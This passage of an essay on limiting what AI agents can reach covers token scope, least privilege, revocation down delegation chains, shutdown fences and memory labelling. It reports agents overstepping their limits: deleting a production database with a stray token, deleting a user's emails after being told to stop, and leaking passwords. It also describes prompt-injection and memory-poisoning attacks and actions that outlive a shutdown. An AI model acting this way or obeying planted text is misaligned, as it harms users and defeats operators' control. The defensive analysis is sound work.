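| Email to an outside address | Within reach: restrict or watch the tool | Refuse, since only the user needs a message | No effect |

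All three tests would keep the agent from deleting repositories or opening the other 24, so the choice among them matters little here. The capability has to be narrow, though, because if it granted every right over the one repository, the agent could delete the project it was supposed to fix. The operator must also remove the old token from the laptop, where the shell could still read it.

The file with the bug has to stay within the agent's reach, because locking everything the agent could damage would stop the repair. The sensible precaution is to make damage reversible, which is easy here because the repository keeps earlier versions and the maintainers review each change.

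The customer records and the file with the bug are equally within reach, because the agent can open both with the same tool. Least privilege separates them, because the agent needs the date code and probably doesn't need the customers' names. The capability covers the whole repository, so it allows both. To protect the records, the operator has to add a rule about individual files, or move the records out of the repository and clear them from its history.

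Least privilege also correctly excludes the storage key, but someone who only lists what the task needs won't discover that the agent can reach it. They would find the key by tracing what the agent can access, provided that they looked through the home directory.

Least privilege gives the best answer in every row, but it requires the most knowledge. The operator has to know what the bug involves, where the customer records are, and that the design document exists. A search based on reach requires less understanding of the task and can turn up things nobody considered when planning it.

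### Keys left lying about

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, using a key that nobody had meant it to use. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting the disk volume that held the data.

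PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the agent went looking for a token and found one in a file "completely unrelated" to its work. The company had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and did not know that it also allowed every other operation on the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider, including deleting volumes. In a passage reproduced by Readwise, Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known.

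Railway agrees that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and that a project token can cover just one environment, such as a test copy. Railway admits that its set-up process did not make the choice clear. Railway's programming interface also deleted the volume at once, whereas customers who deleted a volume from the website had 48 hours to undo it.

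According to the OECD entry, the outage lasted 30 hours. The backups also seemed to be gone, and Crane wrote that the newest one the company could recover was three months old. Railway later recovered the database in full and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

A list of the tasks PocketOS intended for the agent would not have revealed the token. A search of every file the agent could read would have found it, but PocketOS would also have had to check what the token allowed. If PocketOS had considered only the token's purpose, it would have recorded that the agent could change web addresses and missed that it could delete the database. The token's scope determined how much the agent could destroy, so with a token limited to a test environment, the agent could have made the same bad decision without touching the live data.

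### Access through other programs

In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up an AI agent to sort issues posted on its GitHub repository. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent had narrow GitHub permissions, which let it read the repository and write to issues. It could also run shell commands, and any GitHub user could give it text to read by opening an issue.

The sorting job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with another job that released new versions of Cline's software each night. The release job had the credentials for publishing. Someone who took over the sorting agent could therefore tamper with the shared files and reach credentials the agent had no permission to use. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline removed the sorting job only after Khan made the problem public on 9 February, and it missed one token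 when it replaced its credentials.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent they hadn't asked for. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* notes that the intruder reportedly obtained the credentials through the sorting agent, and that Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed. The harm was small compared with what the access allowed, because the intruder could have used the same token to send harmful code to the tool's users. One report in the database puts the tool's downloads at around 90,000 a week.

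Someone reviewing the sorting agent's GitHub permissions would have seen nothing alarming. The step-by-step method would have led from the shell to the cache, then to the release job, and finally to the publishing credentials, but only if the reviewer knew that GitHub lets every automated job in a repository use the cache, even a job not set up to do so. An operator who doesn't know how the platform works may underestimate an agent's reach even after looking for such connections.

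### Unused tools and combinations

Unused tools are easier to find because the agent's own list usually includes them. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's context window. The agent began deleting messages and continued when she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

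Until Yue approved something, the agent only needed to read. A reachability limit and least privilege would both have led her to withhold the ability to delete. Her instruction to wait did not change what the agent could reach, so nothing prevented the deletions once the agent lost track of that instruction.

SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in ordinary use may differ, but even a much lower rate would be a good reason to remove a dangerous tool that the task doesn't need, since the agent might use it despite being told not to.

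An agent's reach also includes anything it can open by combining items, such as an encrypted backup and its password, but an operator who assesses each item separately can miss these combinations. Iyer and Babu acknowledge a similar weakness in their system, which assigns a risk level to each tool even though a tool that is harmless by itself may be dangerous when used in sequence with others.

Leaks are harder to find this way, because an agent that reads private code and emails it to someone gains no new access itself. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

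### Need and sensitivity

An agent's reach can stay the same when its task changes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a repository assistant collects files about the user's machine, some of which may contain secret keys, and sends a report to an outside service. These actions fit the request if the user asked for an analysis that takes account of the machine's set-up and wanted the report sent to that service. If the user asked only for a summary of recent risky changes, kept on the laptop, the assistant has no reason to collect the machine's files or send anything out.

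The reachability limit gives the operator the same list of dangers for both users, which is useful for precautions because the keys are worth protecting in either case. But it can't show that the assistant has exceeded what the second user's task permits. Surapani and colleagues ask whether a call has permission for the task in hand, as well as whether the agent can reach the service.

A reachability limit also doesn't account for how much an item matters. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course material. Fortune (2026) traces this to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent could reach both the real site and the unwanted duplicates. Grigorev restored the data with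 help from the hosting company.

An operator can add information about sensitivity, but this takes judgement. Iyer and Babu's system rates a tool's risk by whether people can reverse what it does, whether outsiders can see the result, and whether it transfers anything of value. Two people who rated the tools independently disagreed about one for updating calendar events, because an event might be a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu settled such disagreements by choosing the higher rating, which is safer but may mean more approvals for trivial changes.

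The same tool can carry very different risks depending on the file. The repository agent's editing tool can fix a spelling mistake in a help page or change the code that calculates customers' bills. A single risk rating for the tool will be wrong for one of these edits.

### What a permitted tool does, and where data goes

The repository agent needs to edit the project's files, and with that access it can repair the date code or hide the fault by deleting the test that reveals it. Both edits use the same tool and permission, so a limit based on reach can't allow one and block the other, much as the sergeant's reason for looking up a number plate didn't matter under the rule in *Van Buren*. The operator needs another check, such as a maintainer who reads the proposed change.

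Email raises the same difficulty. The operator allowed the tool so that the agent could report to the user, but the agent could also use it to send customer records to a stranger. Restricting the tool to the user's address would put the stranger out of the agent's reach, but the agent could still include the records in a message to the user, who might forward it without noticing them.

Coding agents have exposed data without anyone attacking them. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the 13,000 images came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Ticong (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub*, reports that Glow Labs found the images and that the agents exposed them by relying on public workarounds for sharing screenshots.

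A review of the agents' reach might have shown that they could see internal pages and post to public repositories, both of which may have been useful for their work. It would not have identified the particular screenshot that contained a customer's bill. To keep that screenshot from being posted, the operator would need a rule about where data can move, such as Muruaga's ban on reading private material and writing to a public place in the same session. Once an image is public, strangers can copy it, and narrowing the agents' access will not get it back.

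### Needed items out of reach

A reachability limit requires no precaution for the design document in the colleague's drive, because the agent can't damage or leak it. But the agent may need to read the document to learn whether the software should write the day or the month first. If the agent guesses, its repair may pass the tests and still give customers the wrong dates.

Least privilege is usually a reason to remove access, but here it supports adding some. The task justifies reading one document, so the operator has a reason to ask the colleague to share it, though the colleague may refuse. The capability for one repository doesn't cover the document, so the operator would have to supply a separate one.

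An agent that lacks something it needs may also use other things within its reach. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the variables on the machine, which are settings that programs use and often include credentials. It then leaked live passwords. The PocketOS agent likewise looked for a token after it had a credential problem.

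Such cases are a reason both to limit an agent's reach and to make it easy for the agent to ask for what it lacks. If the operator only blocks the design document, the agent might search the user's old emails for a copy. An agent that can ask the colleague for the document has less reason to search, but the operator should still keep the emails out of its reach.

### Instructions hidden in a needed file

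Suppose the file with the date bug includes code that a developer copied from the internet. A comment in that code is a prompt injection that tells any AI agent reading it to email the project's customer records to an outside address. The agent was right to open the file, and all three tests would allow this. If the agent follows the comment, it reads records in the repository it is working on and sends them with a tool the operator permitted.

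David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model makes no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions in documents, but he thinks they may never eliminate the problem.

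His advice is to design for the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. This is close to how *Chimel* treats an arrestee. Officers consider what the person might grab, and they don't have to show that the person intends to grab it. An operator can likewise work out what a misled agent could do without predicting whether anyone will mislead it, so ignoring the agent's purposes is an advantage for this problem.

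The benefit can be put roughly in numbers. Let p be the chance that the agent follows a planted instruction, and L the worst loss possible within its reach. Then

expected loss ≤ p × L

A reachability limit lowers L, while better training mainly lowers p. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can reach 25 repositories of equal value and p is 10%. The expected loss is then at most 2.5 repositories. Training that halves p lowers this limit to 1.25, but confining the original model to one repository lowers it to 0.1. Real repositories differ in value, and if that one repository holds all the customer records, confining the agent to it will help much less.

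Relying on p is also risky because the user may not know its value. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Adversa AI got GitHub's command-line coding agent to leak a file of passwords by having it read a web page with hidden instructions. One model followed the instructions in half of the attempts, and two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user neither chose the model nor saw which one was running. The agent could reach the password file whichever model it used.

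Researchers at Noma Security showed that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and cause GitHub's agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories (Levi, *GitLost*). Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, notes that this depended on the agent having read access across the organisation, and that nobody had confirmed a real attack of this kind. An agent with access only to the public repository might have been just as easy to mislead, but it could not have read the private ones.

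An agent can still do some damage under a tight limit. If the operator removes the shell and the email tool and leaves only the capability for one repository, the agent can't send the customer records to the outside address. It could still copy them into a file that the company ships with its software, or add a security flaw to the repair. Either way, it would use only the rights it needs for its work, so nothing about its access would reveal the misuse.

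Detecting it requires information about where the agent's instructions came from. Surapani and colleagues propose tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of text originated. Before the agent acts, software would check whether the text that prompted the action was allowed to prompt it. The user's request to fix a bug would pass this check, but a comment in copied code would not. The check may be difficult in practice because an agent's decision often draws on many pieces of text.

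Another approach is to settle the agent's plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, explain that a planted instruction then can't add a new step, such as sending an email. They also propose giving the agent only the tools for its current step, so that it can't send email while calculating a total. But planted text can still corrupt the content of a planned step. If the plan is to summarise a report and email the summary to the chief executive, the email may contain whatever an attacker put in the report. The repository agent also has to read the code before it can plan the repair in any detail.

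David C recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the operator would let the stranger do. This would stop most of the harm, but it is awkward for a coding agent. If a customer reported the date bug, the agent would lose the right to edit the code as soon as it read the report, because customers don't have that right.

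Del Rosario and colleagues describe a design that could reduce this problem. One model reads the untrusted text but has no access to the important tools, and it returns only specific facts in a fixed format. A second model, which never sees the original text, decides what to do. For a bug report, the facts might be the date the customer entered and the date the software displayed. The design works less well for the code itself, since the agent that repairs the file has to read it.

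A limit on reach can still help operators detect a misled agent when it tries to go beyond that limit. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts and the failures may reveal them early. If the repository agent requests a payroll file while repairing a date, the refusal gives the operator a reason to check what the agent has been reading. An attack that stays inside the needed repository produces no such refusal, and the maintainers may have to find it when they review the change.

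## When the limit is measured: expiry, revocation and memory

Under *Gant*, courts judge an arrested person's reach when police search the car. But operators set most agent permissions before the work starts, and those permissions stay in force until somebody removes them, whether or not the current task needs them. Such standing access can stop being justified within an hour of being granted. For example, the repository agent's token still works for all 25 repositories after the agent has fixed the bug and has no reason to open any of them.

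### Access for one step at a time

One alternative is to grant access when a step needs it and withdraw it when the step ends. Del Rosario and colleagues propose this for tools, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, applies it to individual files. His system, PORTICO, is a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. In his main example, the agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, and a contract written beforehand lists the second file as available on request. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that stage of the task. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and rejects later attempts to use it. The agent can't keep the stage open by claiming it has more to do, because PORTICO relies on events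 it can observe, such as the results of tests it ran itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same points but never cancelled them, to isolate the effect of withdrawing access. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it does not measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access.

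On 37 tasks, many of which needed something outside the starting permissions, agents under PORTICO succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 97% under a fixed list of allowed tools and paths. With only the starting permissions and no way to request more, they succeeded in 21%. Granting access on request therefore prevented most of these failures. All the runs under PORTICO stayed within the task's scope, compared with 92% under the fixed list. But somebody had to write a contract for each task first, and some of the failures under PORTICO happened because the contracts were too narrow.

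### Expiry and repeated checks

A simpler method is to give an agent a token that expires. If the operator decides to withdraw access early, the agent may still be able to use the token until it expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that the possible damage depends on how fast the holder works. With a minute left on the token, a person making one request a second could make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent making 100 a second could make 6,000.

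Parakhin compares four methods. Here v is the number of operations the agent performs per unit of time, and the last column gives results from a simulation with v = 100.

| Method | Most operations after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Token that expires | v × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| Periodic check with the issuer | v × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice of revocation | v × network delay | 500 |
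| Token limited to n uses | n | 50 |

Only the last limit is independent of the agent's speed. The result was 50 because each token allowed 50 uses. A lower limit would be safer, but the agent would have to renew its token more often, and Parakhin puts the renewal overhead at 2–10%. A count of operations also doesn't measure how harmful each one is. An agent can delete a database with one permitted call, so a dangerous operation may need a fresh check every time.

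Zhang's Agent libOS comes closest to the timing in *Gant*. A capability can have an expiry date and a limited number of uses, and the software checks it immediately before carrying out an action, even if it approved the same request earlier. If an operator restores an agent from a saved copy that includes a permission the operator has since revoked, the permission stays revoked.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar check by an online service. The agent has a mandate, which records what it may do and expires on a set date. The service issues a short-lived token only after verifying that the mandate is still valid and covers the requested action. The token is tied to a key held in secure hardware, so a stolen copy is of little use without the key. If the organisation that manages the agent's identity revokes it, the hardware destroys the key.

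### Permissions along a chain

Expiry is harder to manage when agents delegate work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a rule for this. Let Kᵢ(t) be the permissions recorded for party i in the chain that have not expired at time t. The last agent's effective permissions are

K*(t) = K₀(t) ∩ K₁(t) ∩ … ∩ Kₙ(t)

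so it can do only what every party's unexpired grant allows. Tallam also applies attenuation to time. A grant may not outlast the one it came from, and no grant may be open-ended. For a long job, the operator has to renew the grant at intervals.

Suppose a user starts the repository agent at 10:00 with permissions that expire at different times. That agent hands the repair to a second agent, which hands the testing to a third. The user's own access lasts all day.

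| Agent | Read the code | Change the code | Read the error log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository agent | until 12:00 | until 11:00 | until 12:00 |
| Repair agent | until 11:30 | until 10:45 | no access |
| Test agent | until 11:00 | until 10:30 | no access |

At 10:20 the test agent can read and change the code. At 10:40 it can only read the code, although the repair agent can still read and change it. By 11:10 the test agent has no access, the repair agent can read the code, and the repository agent can read the code and the log.

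In this example each agent's own grant always expires first, so the intersection changes nothing. The intersection becomes useful when a grant is wrong. If a fault gave the test agent permission to change the code until 11:30, that grant would still be in force at 10:50, but the intersection would exclude it because the repair agent's permission ended at 10:45.

The formula does not account for early withdrawal. Each set records what a party held when it delegated the work. If the user withdraws the repository agent's right to change code at 10:15, the recorded sets still let the test agent make changes until 10:30. This is similar to judging an arrested person's reach at the time of the arrest, as some courts do. To measure an agent's permissions at the time of use, the system also needs a way to revoke grants and pass the revocation down the chain.

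### Revoking access down the chain

*NostrAgent* (2026) describes a design in which an operator revokes a delegation by publishing a new version of its record with the status "revoked". A service that receives a request from the test agent traces the chain of delegations back towards the user. If it finds a revoked link, it stops and refuses the request.

Some agents have more than one source of authority. A test agent might work for two repair agents, and revoking one repair agent's authority shouldn't stop the test agent's work for the other. *VERA* (2026) therefore aims to remove only the authority that depended on the revoked link, so that the test agent keeps whatever it holds through another valid path.

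An operator can also make sub-agents' credentials depend on a regular signal from their parent agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which sub-agents lose their authority within a limited time after the parent stops proving that it is running. This works well when the parent crashes, but less well when the parent is following an attacker's instructions, because it may keep sending the signal.

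*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) addresses this second case by separating the authority an agent received from how much of that authority it may use at a given time. If a security alert indicates that the repository agent is compromised, the system can reduce the authority that agents below it may use, even though their credentials are still valid. The system refuses a request if it lacks a status report it needs. The paper presents a model without measurements, and the model depends on something else detecting the compromise in time.

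Fast delegation can make fast revocation harder. Under one common standard, an agent has to contact a central service for a narrower token each time it delegates. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) lets agents narrow their tokens locally, by adding restrictions that later holders can't remove. This made the narrowing itself about 30 times faster and cut the total delay from delegation by about half. But if the central service takes no part in a handover, it may have no record of whom to notify when the operator revokes something. Parakhin cites the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation across chains of such handovers is "largely unsolved". *CAPMAS* still has services check a token centrally when an agent uses it, so the operator can at least refuse it then.

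### What it takes to secure an agent

Police can put things out of a person's reach by handcuffing the person and locking them in a car. An agent's reach may be spread over several programs and machines, so an operator who wants to do the same has to revoke its tokens, stop its processes and cut off its sub-agents.

Stopping only the main process can leave much of this reach intact. If the user closes the repository agent's program on the laptop, a test agent on another machine keeps running with its own token. A job the repository agent has already sent to the build server stays in the queue, and the server will run it with the server's own passwords. Revoking the GitHub token as well would not cancel that job, because the server has already accepted it.

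*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which all the usual signs of a successful shutdown are misleading. Before the shutdown, an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then receives confirmation that the task was cancelled, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

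In the proposed solution, the operator first retires the agent's authority, so that nothing can issue new permissions under it. Each service then installs a "fence", which checks actions at the point where they take effect and refuses any that rely on the retired authority. The operator also has to account for messages in transit between services. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and the operator must not treat the agent as secured.

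Zhu and Wang tried this in 17 test cases on a local system. An action scheduled before the shutdown still took effect in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that retired the authority without a fence. With both parts in place, the software refused the action, even after a restart. The tests used no real outside services, so they are better evidence for the reasoning than for how a company's systems would behave.

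Open-source frameworks for building agents have similar gaps. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the six frameworks ask for approval before an action. In those five, while one action waited for a person's decision, another from the same step could go ahead.

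Khan's fix is a separate program that every action has to pass through. It blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. Its guarantee covers only actions that go through it, so it wouldn't stop an agent that used the forgotten storage key from an unconfined shell. The operator would also have to find and replace that key to secure the repository agent.

### Memory as retained reach

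Revoking access to a file prevents an agent from opening it again, but the agent may already have its contents. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that cancelling a handle does not change the agent's earlier context. Similarly, an officer who returns a suspect's letters still knows what they said. Software can also save an agent's notes word for word and supply them to a different agent months later.

If an agent saved a copy of a credential, such as a storage key, the operator can make the copy useless by replacing the credential. But if it saved ordinary information, such as a list of customers' addresses, changing the original file's permissions won't affect the saved copy, so a single reading may be enough to give the agent lasting access to the information.

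*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, describes how one session affects the next. Before session t, the software retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by earlier sessions, xₜ is the user's new request and ρ is the retrieval method. The permissions for the new task do not appear in this formula, so unless the retrieval method includes a check of its own, the agent may receive information that the new task gives it no right to read.

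For example, the repository agent might read the customer records while fixing the date bug on Monday and save a summary that includes some names. On Thursday the user asks it to write a public help page about date formats and gives it access only to the documentation. Monday's summary also concerns dates, so the agent's memory may return it. Someone tracing the agent's reach on Thursday should therefore start with its memory as well as its tools.

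Shared memory extends the problem to other agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that moving a private entry into shared memory can give a second agent evidence that the first collected for a different task. This can happen even if no one has given the second agent access to the original source.

### False and outdated notes

Memory can also preserve an attacker's influence. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes an attack called sleeper memory poisoning, in which outside content causes an assistant to save an invented fact about its user. The assistant may use it in a later conversation, after the original content is gone. The attack caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save such memories. If a comment in copied code led the repository agent to note that the maintainers don't mind deleted tests, the note would remain after the comment was deleted.

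Detectors that examined a model's internal activity separated poisoned examples from clean ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell to between 0.74 and 0.85 when researchers adapted a detector from one model to another. Most operators of commercial models could not use such a detector because they can't see the model's internal activity.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve notes freely, but that this also gives attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks made through these notes. One likely reason is that a defence may treat web pages as untrusted but the agent's own notes as trusted.

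Outdated notes can do harm even without an attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a revoked company policy together with its replacement. They then asked agents running on nine models to make a decision that the policy governed. In one of nine scenarios, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

Two of the systems returned the old policy every time and ranked it above the new one, though mem0 did so only because the researchers had switched off a filter that is on by default. With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Telling agents to ignore superseded facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was current.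 A filter that removed revoked records before the agents saw them reduced the rate to zero.

The filter succeeds because it checks a record's status at the moment of use, but it needs a reliable mark to check. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change of policy as ordinary text, three systems, including mem0, stored both versions and never marked the old one as revoked. A fourth, Zep, often marked it but did not pass the mark to the application. The researchers built another filter that looks for contradictions between records. It helped in some of these cases but also withheld some policies that were still in force.

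### Separating, labelling and deleting memory

The most direct remedy is to give each task its own memory. Zhang's system comes close to this by giving each agent process a separate area. The summary from Monday would then be unavailable on Thursday, and a false note could mislead the agent only during the task in which it saved the note. But the agent would also lose harmless notes, such as how to run the project's tests, and would have to work out that information again. Separating memory by task also doesn't remove text that stays in the agent's context during one long task.

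Labels allow some notes to carry over. *ClawMMU* (2026) attaches a label to each piece of memory that records who produced it, where an agent may use it, which sources it came from and how much authority it has. When an agent combines several pieces into a summary m, the label follows from those of its sources:

scope(m) = scope(s₁) ∩ scope(s₂) ∩ … ∩ scope(sₙ)

authority(m) = the lowest authority among s₁, …, sₙ

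The agent therefore couldn't use the summary of the customer records for the help page. Text from a web page has the lowest level of authority, so the agent may read it but not act on it, and summarising the page doesn't raise its authority. The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) follows a similar rule and relies on the platform's records rather than a note's own wording, since someone planting a note could easily write that the owner had approved it.

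The intersection can be too strict. If the agent summarises twenty files and one of them is private, it can use the whole summary only where it could use the private file. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tries to avoid this by labelling each claim separately. The agent could then reuse a public fact about the date format even if the next sentence of its summary named a customer. But the software has to match every claim to the right source, and a wrong match could release the customer's name.

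Deleting the note also removes the restriction problem, if the operator can find every copy. The agent may have repeated Monday's summary in later notes or passed it to a sub-agent. According to Shen and colleagues, the survey of memory security found that incomplete deletion leaves content behind, and it treats verified forgetting as an open problem. Labels can help because they record where each note came from. In *ClawMMU*, when an owner revokes a source, everything derived from it also becomes invalid. This covers only memory that the software tracks, so it would miss a customer's name that the agent had copied into a file or an email.

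An operator may also want to keep what it could delete, because after an incident investigators may need to know what the agent had in its memory when it acted. If a note is false or outdated, the operator can keep it for investigators but withhold it from the agent. That isn't enough for a customer who wants her details erased, because the company still has them.
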